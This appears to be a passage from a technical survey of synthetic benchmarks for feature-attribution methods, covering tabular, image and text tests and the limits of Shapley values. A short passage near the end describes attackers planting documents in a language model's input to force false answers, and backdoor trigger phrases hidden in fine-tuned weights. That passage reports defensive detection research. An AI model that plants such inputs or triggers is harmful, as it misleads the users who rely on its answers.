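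Both results are calculated correctly. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) follows earlier work in recommending marginal values for questions about the model, such as why it refused a loan, and conditional values for questions about the data, such as which RNA measurements matter for drug response.

Conditional values are also the same for any models that agree on every row that can occur. If rent were an exact copy of income, the functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ would give every applicant the same score. For an applicant at $(1, 1)$, the conditional values are one half each under all three functions. The marginal values are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. They show which columns each function uses, but computing them requires evaluating the function on combinations of income and rent that cannot occur.

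### How correlation changes the scores

XAI-Bench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, draws tables mainly from normal distributions in which every pair of columns has the same correlation $\rho$. The label is a linear, piecewise linear or piecewise constant function of the columns, or a sum of curves such as cosines and absolute values. After training a model on the table, the researchers apply five measures to each attribution method:

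- Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores and the change in expected output when one column becomes unknown.
- Monotonicity is how often a column changes the output more than the next one in the ranking, as the tester reveals them in order.
- ROAR is the retraining test described earlier.
- GT-Shapley is the correlation with conditional Shapley values computed from the true distribution.
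- Infidelity compares the effect of random noise on the output with the effect that the scores predict. Lower is better.

These results are for a neural network trained on the sum-of-curves labels with $\rho = 0.5$. SHAPR is a version of SHAP for dependent columns. MAPLE combines a local linear model with similar training examples, L2X looks for the most informative columns, and breakDown picks the columns with the largest effects one at a time.

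| Method | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | ROAR | GT-Shapley | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.019 |
| L2X | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.13 | 0.126 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.114 |

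Monotonicity hardly separates any method from random scores. L2X does no better than chance on faithfulness and GT-Shapley but comes second on infidelity.

SHAPR's lead over SHAP on GT-Shapley reflects the choice of standard, because SHAPR is designed to estimate conditional values and SHAP assumes independent columns. In the loan example, a method that returned the exact marginal values, 1 and 0, would correctly identify which column the model uses, but its correlation with the conditional values, 0.2 and 0.8, would be −1, the worst possible score.

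Faithfulness generally fell as the columns became more correlated. On the linear labels, most methods scored above 0.9 when the columns were independent, but LIME's score dropped by up to 90 per cent at $\rho = 0.99$. MAPLE's score stayed fairly stable on two of the other label types, so the ranking of methods changed with the correlation. The ranking also changed with the model, since MAPLE did much worse on a decision tree.

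Some of this fall comes from the faithfulness measure itself. If a linear model gives column $i$ the weight $w_i$, its marginal Shapley value is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The measure compares this with $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i \mid \text{other columns}])$. The two are equal when the columns are independent. At $\rho = 0.99$ the other columns predict $x_i$ almost exactly, so the second quantity is small and only weakly correlated with the first. Even exact marginal Shapley values would get a low score.

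Liu and colleagues also imitated a real wine-quality dataset. They drew normally distributed data with the same covariances as its 11 chemical measurements, and labelled each row with a nearest-neighbour model of the real wines. SHAPR's scores for a decision tree correlated at 0.95 with the conditional Shapley values, but the method came last on ROAR, with 0.55 against 0.70 for random scores. The method that ranks first on such a benchmark can therefore depend on the measure used.

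### Whose formula is the answer

A synthetic dataset can have three possible answer keys: the function that produced the labels, the function that a trained model computes, or, if someone built the model by hand, its weights. XAI-Bench uses the trained model because all its measures are computed from the model's outputs. *OpenXAI* objects that models trained on XAI-Bench's tables may not follow the formula behind the labels, but this would matter only if that formula were the answer key.

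The objection does apply to benchmarks that score attributions against the label function. An accurate model may use columns that are correlated with the ones that determine the label, just as the network could use the tumours instead of the timestamp. Attribution methods also evaluate the model on baseline inputs and on combinations of values that never occur, so the label function is a valid ground truth only if the model learned to follow it on those inputs too.

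*OpenXAI* tries to guarantee, through the design of its data, that a model uses the same columns as the labelling rule. Its generator, SynthGauss, creates ten well-separated clusters of rows with 20 columns that are independent within each cluster. Each cluster has its own labelling rule, in which every column has a one-in-four chance of affecting the label. A theorem states that the most accurate possible model uses the right columns in every cluster. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, reply that real training produces imperfect models. *OpenXAI*'s own neural network classified 90 per cent of this data correctly, and its logistic regression 82 per cent.

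The theorem also covers only the clusters. The centre of the third cluster is at 6 on the third column and at 0 on the others. A network has to use the third column to determine which rule applies, even if that rule ignores the column. Setting the column to zero moves a row from this cluster into the empty space between clusters, where the theorem does not constrain the network. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline passes through that space, so it might correctly give the third column a high score, which would be an error under the label rule.

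*OpenXAI*'s published ground-truth scores compare attributions with the coefficients of a logistic regression. On a real table of home-loan applications, the gradient and integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the coefficients, while SHAP and gradient times input had 0.29. The gradient was certain to succeed, as with the linear classifiers discussed earlier. Integrated gradients matched it because the experiment left out the usual multiplication by the input. With that step and a zero baseline, integrated gradients would rank the columns exactly as gradient times input does and would also score 0.29.

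### A label formula and a network that learned the noise

The most recent benchmark of this kind has the same weakness. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes an attribution method and tests it against four others on synthetic tables. The method is gradient times input with a filter. It averages the outer products of the gradients $g_i$ at the $n$ training rows,

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

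and keeps only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed 1 per cent of the largest. Multiplying a new row's gradient by this filtered matrix strengthens directions that were common in training and removes rare ones.

Each of the three synthetic tables has 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. Each class's score is linear in five columns in one table, nonlinear in five columns in another, and built from products of six columns in the third. The label is the class with the highest score after adding random noise. The answer key for each column is the slope of the class's true score with respect to that column, times the column's value, without the sign. The results table gives the rank correlation with this key, followed by the share of attribution on irrelevant columns.

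| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64 / 0.16 | 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.70 / 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.43 / 0.54 |

The correlations understate how well the methods perform, because ties in the answer key lower the highest score a method can get. In the linear table, 15 of the 20 columns tie at zero. A method that gives these columns even slightly different scores cannot get a rank correlation above 0.76, even if it ranks the other five perfectly. The limit is lower for the other tables, where each class depends on only two to four columns.

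The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on training labels that contained random noise, so they had learned the noise along with the formula. They may therefore use some of the columns marked irrelevant in the key. A filter that removes rare gradient directions would bring the attributions closer to the label formula, but it could also hide what the network does with an individual row. Katakam scores only correctly classified rows because a network may use different features when it is wrong, but it may also do so when it is right. Shuffling the irrelevant columns and measuring the change in output would show how much the networks depend on them.

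Another problem is that the answer key treats each class separately, so it would credit a column that raised all three class scores equally, even though that column could not affect the label. Katakam used ROAR on two real tables and found no clear winner, and AGOP-IxG came last on one of them.

### Networks with known workings

Replacing the trained model with a hand-built one removes the doubt about which features the model uses. Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generated transparent classifiers for which the reason for each decision is known by design. For example, if the rule is to refuse a loan when income is low and debts are high, the correct explanation of a refusal contains those two columns. But a rule has no layers or gradients, so such classifiers can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs, such as LIME. Miró-Nicolau and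 colleagues, who include Guidotti, acknowledge this limit.

XAI-Units uses neural networks with hand-set weights, so it can test gradient methods too. Each small network performs one operation, by analogy with the unit tests that programmers write for single functions. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. These are the mean squared errors for three of the operations, with the hand-set network first and the trained one second:

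| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 |
| LIME | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 |

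Every method can handle a weighted sum. In the interaction network, a yes-or-no column $c$ determines the weight on another column $x$. Suppose the weight is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$. For the input $x = 2$, $c = 1$, the output is 6. The answer key is computed by setting $x$ to zero first, which lowers the output to 0, so $x$ gets all 6 points. Changing $c$ then has no effect, so $c$ gets none. If $c$ were set to zero first, it would get 4 points and $x$ would get 2. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving 4 to $x$ and 2 to $c$, and the benchmark counts this as an error. Because the scores depend on the order of removal, the tester has to choose a definition of importance even when the weights are set by hand.

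On the conflict network, Kernel SHAP has an error of 0.470 and Shapley value sampling has an error of 0.055. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so the gap must come from the estimation. A user who saw only the Kernel SHAP result might wrongly blame the Shapley value itself.

The hand-set networks also exposed a software fault. In one of them, some columns add the same amount to every class score, so they cannot affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these columns zero attribution, but the version in Captum, a popular attribution library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied at the wrong output. Moving the step reduced the error to zero. On the trained networks the error was only 0.002, so the fault could easily have gone unnoticed in an ordinary benchmark.

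### A network that counts colours

*AttributionLab* applies the same approach to images. Its designers first trained a network on two pictures, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both correctly using only the objects at the edge. This supports their objection to relying on planted correlations, although two pictures are a very small training set.

The designers set a network's weights by hand so that it names the most common patch colour in an image. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. Every pixel of the most common patch colour counts equally for the answer, every pixel of the other patch colours counts equally against it, and background pixels have no effect. Any unplanned colour activates extra channels with random effects, to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar data.

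Methods differed in what they got right:

- DeepSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by passing differences back through the layers, found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for the answer with evidence against it.
- Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation found many of the pixels in favour of the answer but none of those against it.
- LIME's result depended strongly on which of two standard algorithms cut the image into segments, because every pixel in a segment gets the same score.
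- Integrated gradients improved greatly when the baseline changed from black, with colour values of (0, 0, 0), to the true background, (20, 20, 20). The two shades look almost the same to a person, but the network treats black as an unplanned colour.

Integrated gradients improves partly because this choice of baseline forces all the attribution onto the patches, regardless of how the network uses them. The same effect occurs in the earlier example of the X-ray without its timestamp.

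A simpler task in *AttributionLab* has a similar flaw. The network counts the white pixels on a black image and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were almost perfect on this task. The correct map is 1 for each white pixel and 0 for each black one, which is identical to the image, so a method that returned the image without using the network would also be perfect. The signed scores on the colour task are harder to achieve by accident.

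The designed network can also be used to check other tests of attribution methods, such as the insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and tracks the output. Across eight methods, the ranking from this test had a rank correlation of 0.02 with the ranking from the known answer. Without the network's random response to unplanned colours, the correlation was 0.42. For the deletion test, the correlations were 0.47 with the random response and 0.61 without it. This supports the earlier objection that such tests partly measure a network's response to strange inputs.

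Certainty about the weights comes at a cost. To recognise the colour value 5, for instance, *AttributionLab* combines units of the form

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big), \qquad I_5(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>4}(x) - I_{>5}(x)\big)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 4$ to 1 at $x = 5$ and returns to 0 at $x = 6$. A pixel of the right colour is therefore exactly at the peak, where the slope is undefined and the software assigns a value by convention. A trained network would be unlikely to have so much of the data at such points, so the gradient results may be due more to this design than to the methods.

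*AttributionLab* suggests that a method that fails in a simple setting may also fail in a complex one. The conflict test in XAI-Units shows that this isn't always so. In its hand-built network, one column cancels another's contribution. The hand-set weights make the gradient zero when this happens, so gradient methods give neither column any credit. The error of integrated gradients was only about a third as large in the trained networks as in the hand-built one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so some gradient remains.

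## Planted words in text classification

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A gradient method therefore produces several hundred scores for each token, and the tester has to combine them into one. How the tester combines them can decide whether the method finds a planted word. Bastings and colleagues give an example from a film-review classifier, in which the token "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from one version of the gradient, the lowest from gradient times input and from LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer could not tell from these scores whether the classifier was judging films by their actors.

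### Documents stitched together from sentences

An early comparison of explanation methods for text used no planted words. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) trained networks to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They then shuffled the sentences of the test posts and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a network labelled a hybrid "electronics", the word that an explanation method ranked as most important should come from an electronics post. The design resembles the grids of photographs described earlier, and the methods are scored with the pointing game.

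A randomly chosen word was a hit about 20 per cent of the time. LRP, DeepLIFT and LIMSSE scored between 78 and 89 per cent on five types of network. LIMSSE is a version of LIME that shows the network runs of one to six words. The length (L2 norm) of the gradient vector scored 79 per cent on a convolutional network but only 25 to 47 per cent on the four networks with recurrent parts, which read a text in sequence.

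Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key is imperfect, because a positive review can contain negative sentences. Their second test used unaltered sentences and a network that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, so the most important word should usually be the subject. When the network predicted correctly, LRP ranked the subject highest 86 to 91 per cent of the time. LIMSSE did so only 62 to 67 per cent of the time, about the same as always picking the last word before the verb. LIMSSE cannot detect a link between words more than six places apart.

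### Three rules for invented words

Bastings and colleagues planted the signal itself, in the form of invented tokens such as #0 and #1. In these examples, written for a film-review classifier, label 1 means "positive":

| Shortcut | Example | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | The plot drags #1 and the jokes fall flat. | Positive | #1 means positive, #0 negative |
| Token in context | The contoken plot drags and the jokes #1 fall flat. | Positive | The same, but only if "contoken" is also present |
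| Ordered pair | The plot #1 drags and the jokes #0 fall flat. | Positive | Whichever token comes first gives the label |

The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone doesn't indicate how good the film is. For these rules, the researchers also inserted only one of the two tokens into some of the original texts without changing their labels. Without these decoys, a network could learn to predict "positive" from #1 alone and ignore "contoken".

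They applied each rule to three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2, about 20 tokens each), longer film reviews (IMDB, about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic. For each pairing of rule and dataset, they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network. On texts where only the shortcut predicts the label, all 18 networks were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while networks trained on the original data were 50 per cent accurate.

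The table gives precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Each cell lists the values for SST2, IMDB and the Wikipedia comments, in that order.

| Network and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
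| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.44 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |
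| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.95 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |

On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings and 0.87 in the worst. Bastings and colleagues also measured the mean rank, which is how far down the ranking a developer has to read to see every shortcut token. For the L2 norm of the gradient, it was one or two tokens in every setting. For gradient times input, it was 214 on the long reviews with the token-in-context rule.

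The ranking of methods nearly reverses on the LSTM. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, and the L2 norm did badly on pairs, which matches the earlier result for recurrent networks. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has skip connections. Testing only single tokens would also have been misleading, because gradient times input's perfect scores on the LSTM fell to as low as 0.35 with two tokens.

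### Why the combining step matters

Suppose an embedding has four components. The gradient for the planted token is $(4, -4, 3, -3)$, and the gradient for an ordinary word is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$.

| Token | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 2.0 |

The output is far more sensitive to the planted token, but the positive and negative components of its gradient cancel in the mean, so the ordinary word ranks first. The mean measures how the output changes when every embedding component rises by the same amount, a direction with no particular meaning in an embedding. The L2 norm is the steepest slope in any direction. According to Bastings and colleagues, an earlier study recovered only 12 to 13 per cent of single-token shortcuts in SST2 because it used the mean. However, the norm is never negative, so a developer can't use it to determine which label the token favours.

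Gradient times input can cancel in the same way. If the planted token's embedding is $(1, 1, 2, 2)$, the product is $4 - 4 + 6 - 6 = 0$. Its failure on BERT may have a more specific cause. BERT begins by rescaling each embedding to a standard size, so if the software takes the embedding just before that step, doubling the embedding hardly changes the output. Gradient times input measures the effect of this kind of scaling, so it would be close to zero for every token. This would also explain why integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT settings, since the path from zero to the embedding changes only the embedding's scale.

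The integrated gradients row for BERT in the table uses the mask token, which stands for a hidden word, as its baseline. On long reviews with a single planted token, precision was 0.99 with this baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token, which fills unused space. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut could not use precision to choose among these baselines, because measuring it requires knowing which tokens are correct.

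### What the accuracy check proves for a pair of tokens

The accuracy check is convincing for single tokens but weaker for pairs. Every text in the shortcut-only test contains the complete shortcut, so a network that used #1 but not "contoken" would be just as accurate. For ordered pairs, a network could rely on only the first indicator in the text. A correct attribution for either network would identify one token and get a precision of 0.5, close to the gradient norm's score on the LSTM.

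The decoys discourage half-learned rules, because a network that relies on one token of the pair makes mistakes on texts that contain only one. Accuracy on held-out decoys would show whether the network had learned the whole rule. For each text, deleting one token of the pair and measuring the output would show whether the prediction depends on that token. The BERT result is less open to this doubt, because the gradient norm ranked both tokens at the top.

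The results come from one training run per setting, so chance could explain small gaps, such as LIME's 0.77 against 0.71, though it is unlikely to explain the gradient norm's success on nine separately trained BERT models. The invented tokens are also unlike any real word, and Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments raise the possibility that they would stand out even if they were unrelated to the label. A control network trained with #0 and #1 scattered at random would show whether they do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, nevertheless singles out the protocol as important, because words that people mark as evidence cannot show what a model relies on.

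### Articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues avoided conspicuous tokens by planting the signal in articles. They randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Only the articles then predicted the label, and a network reached over 97 per cent accuracy.

The test evaluated attention, a part of the network that computes a weighted average over the positions in the text. Many researchers read these weights as attributions. The first network gave the articles barely more weight than their share of the words.

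In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. The other half also used a single article throughout, but it was chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 networks on each dataset, which again reached over 97 per cent accuracy. The table gives the average percentage of attention, with the percentage of words in brackets.

| Location of the signal | Informative articles | Uninformative articles | Other words |
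|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 10.3 (7.9) | none | 89.7 (92.1) |
| Articles in the first half | 15.9 (4.1) | 5.9 (3.8) | 78.2 (92.1) |
| Articles in the second half | 12.0 (3.8) | 12.6 (4.1) | 75.4 (92.1) |

In the last row, both kinds of article got about three times their share of attention, so attention picked out articles without separating informative ones from uninformative ones. Results also varied widely between runs. In the second row, the standard deviation for informative articles was 25.7 percentage points. One network put its attention only on informative articles, and a researcher who had trained just that network might have concluded that attention works.

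This is less surprising given that a recurrent layer mixes each word's representation with those of the words around it before the attention step, so the weight on "beer" can carry information about the "the" in front of it. A weight also measures how much of a representation the network passes on, not whether that representation contains anything about the label. These are good reasons not to treat attention as attribution, but they aren't evidence of a fault in the network.

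Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier receives only those. On the simple dataset, nearly all of these models selected articles almost perfectly. The exception could select only about 7 per cent of the words and tended to take the first few in the review, though it still included some articles.

On the harder datasets, the models still selected almost only articles, but they missed some informative ones and included uninformative ones. These errors were worse in the version trained by reinforcement learning. The structure of a rationale model guarantees that unselected words do not directly influence the classifier, but not that every selected word matters, and one informative article is enough for a correct answer.

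### Gendered words

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used real, meaningful words. They collected 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt" and "They touch the heart of their Aunt". The model has to classify each sentence as female, male or non-binary. In a second dataset, every gendered word changes, so "Aunt" becomes "Uncle" or "Parent's Sibling".

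They trained BERT in several ways, from adjusting only the final layer to adjusting nearly everything, and scored eight attribution methods by mass accuracy. When only the words for the subject changed, most methods put less than a quarter of their attribution on those words. Scores were often higher when all the gendered words changed. Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT. No method matched a baseline computed from the covariance between each word and the label, without using the model.

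That baseline has the same advantage as Pattern in the earlier tests on images, because the benchmark defines a correct attribution by association with the label. Some attributions that the benchmark counts as wrong may describe the model accurately. In the subject-only dataset, a sentence can contain both "she" and "him", and the model has to identify which is the subject, so words that help it do this would act like suppressors. The verb is also a useful clue, because it changes from "touches" to "touch" in the non-binary version, but a method that highlighted it would score worse under an answer key limited to gendered words.

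Retraining or fine-tuning BERT's embeddings improved the scores, and a small model trained only on these sentences scored much better than BERT. Wilming and colleagues conclude that gender bias from BERT's original training distorts the attributions. A model might still connect "kitchen" with women, for example. This is plausible, but the small model also differs from BERT in size and design. Replacing "kitchen" with a neutral word and measuring the change in output would show whether the model uses the word. If it does, the attribution correctly reflects the model's bias.

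### Shortcuts proposed by a language model

Invented tokens and rewritten articles test only the shortcuts that a researcher thinks of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automates the search for shortcuts. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The program runs every pattern on the data and keeps those that are associated with a label in two separate samples. It then applies the two checks of reliance described earlier, and a second language model checks that each rewritten text keeps its meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept their correct label.

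The clearest finding is that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on a pattern in sentence pairs where the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". Yet the pattern's odds ratio with the label "contradiction" was 10.01, far above the 2.86 for "never" alone.

On film reviews, the program found strongly predictive words but confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are central to the task. The rewriting also makes this result likely, since a language model that replaces "dreadful" with "awful" keeps the sentiment the same, and the prediction should stay the same too. The test therefore shows that BERT did not depend on those exact words, but it may still have used their meaning.

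Rewrites often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect can overstate the importance of any one of them. *UNMASK* doesn't score attribution methods, but its confirmed patterns could serve as more natural answer keys than #0 and #1, at least where the patterns are particular words that a method can highlight.

### Generative language models

BERT and LSTMs are small and old by 2026 standards. Few planted-word tests of attribution use generative language models, and as of December 2026 there was no known test on a large current model.

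In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) had GPT-2, a generative model from 2019, answer "A" for a negative film review and "B" for a positive one. In 72 training reviews, about 0.3 per cent of the total, they replaced an actor's name so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 per cent when the original name was replaced with that of the actor from the negative reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70 to 33 per cent when it was replaced with that of the actor from the positive reviews.

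Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in the last layers, which react to the name before the model has read the whole review. Switching these heads off reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 to 6 percentage points. They then built an attribution method on this finding, head-based token attribution:

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i = \sum_{h \in H} A_{h,i}\, D_{h,i}$$

Here $H$ is the set of heads that push the answer strongly towards one label, $A_{h,i}$ is the attention weight from head $h$ to token $i$, and $D_{h,i}$ is how much the information the head reads from that token favours one answer over the other. The plain attention weights in the beer reviews lacked this second factor.

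The test used 1,000 positive reviews to compare the score of the "bad" actor's name with that of a random name in the same place. This controls well for conspicuousness because both are names. The new method and LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. The new method also left a wider gap between the two scores, which would make it easier to set a threshold, and it needs one pass through the model, while LIME needed 3,000.

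The comparison favours the new method because its inventors designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes this shortcut. It also doesn't show whether the name ranks above the other words in the review, which a developer who didn't already suspect the name would need to know. Eshuijs and colleagues add that a full stop at the end of a sentence can accumulate information from the words before it. The method might then highlight the full stop.

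Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, also used GPT-2 but attributed its output to internal features instead of words. They added a sentiment clause to neutral sentences, or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, and checked whether the methods identified the features whose activity had changed. The AUC was 0.79 for insertions and 0.52, close to chance, for deletions. Methods that agreed well with one another agreed poorly with the measured effect of changing each feature, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right.

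Other work on language models plants whole passages. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes experiments in which an attacker adds several documents to a model's input, all supporting the same false answer, and the defender has to find them. The highest attention on any planted text fell as the number of planted documents grew. This is the problem of redundant features again, and it suggests that a defender who looks for one standout passage will do worse when more are planted. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) plants a trigger phrase and decoys that share some of its wording, but its method searches the model's weights instead of scoring the words of an input.

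Researchers who propose attribution methods for large models usually test them by deleting tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares methods on six models and seven prompts by removing or keeping the top-ranked tokens and measuring the probability of a fixed response. These tests have the faults described at the start. Bastings and colleagues' protocol needs only a model that the tester can fine-tune, so researchers could already apply it to much larger models with public weights.

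## Reliance on combinations, on absence and on features without a location

Two of the shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues planted in film reviews each consisted of a pair of tokens, and an attribution method got full marks for ranking both tokens at the top. A developer who saw the tokens #0 and #1 highlighted would still not know that their order determined the label, because a list of scores cannot express a rule that connects features. Even exactly calculated scores can fail to identify the features themselves.

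### XOR and AND

XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1. AND outputs 1 when both are. The simplest Shapley value for such functions is the one that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls Baseline Shapley, in which a feature keeps its baseline value until it is revealed. With a baseline of zero, the first feature's score for XOR at the input $(1, 1)$ is

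$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big] = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(0 - 1) = 0$$

By symmetry the second feature also gets 0, yet changing either feature flips the output.

At $(1, 0)$ the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0, because the second feature's value equals its baseline and revealing it never changes the output. But setting the second feature to 1 would change the output from 1 to 0. For AND at $(1, 1)$, each feature gets one half, as in the earlier example of the smaller of two numbers.

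Other baselines produce different scores. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) average the output over every possible value of the features not yet revealed. The table gives the scores of the first and second features.

| Rule and input | Output | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 and 0 | −1 and 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
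| XOR at (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| AND at (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.375 and 0.375 |

Averaging shows that both features matter but not which rule combines them, because XOR at $(1, 0)$ and AND at $(1, 1)$ both give two equal positive scores.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that, for the same model and input, integrated gradients can give most features opposite signs depending on whether the baseline is zero or the mean. According to the paper, this is a failure only if a researcher leaves the baseline unstated or presents the result as the one true attribution. That standard is reasonable for a researcher with a definite question, but it doesn't help an engineer looking for an unknown cue.

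Shapley values can also fail to reflect how strongly the output responds to each feature. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with independent features that average zero. All three features get a score of 1, although the output is twice as sensitive to $x_2$ or $x_3$ as to $x_1$. For a product of $d$ such features, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows that every feature gets $f(x)/d$, regardless of its own value.

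Measures of importance over a whole dataset also have trouble with XOR. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020), a measure of the dependence between each feature alone and the label gave 0 for both features. A Shapley version, which also considers the features together, gave 0.265 for each. The importance score built into XGBoost, a decision-tree library, gave 1 to one feature and 0 to the other.

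### Rules with a switch

Huang and Marques-Silva analyse a function in which one feature selects which of the other two counts. If $x_1 = 1$ the output equals $x_2$, and if $x_1 = 0$ it equals $x_3$. At the input $(1, 0, 1)$ the output is therefore 0, and $x_3$ has no effect on it as long as $x_1$ stays at 1. The Shapley formula gives these scores:

| Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
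| Zero | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average over all inputs | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.125 |

With a zero baseline, the feature that the output copies gets a score of 0 and the ignored feature gets 0.5, because revealing $x_3$ before $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1. These scores correctly divide up the change from the baseline, so Huang and Marques-Silva go too far when they conclude from such cases that Shapley values are inadequate for explanation. But the scores are misleading if read as a list of the features this decision depended on.

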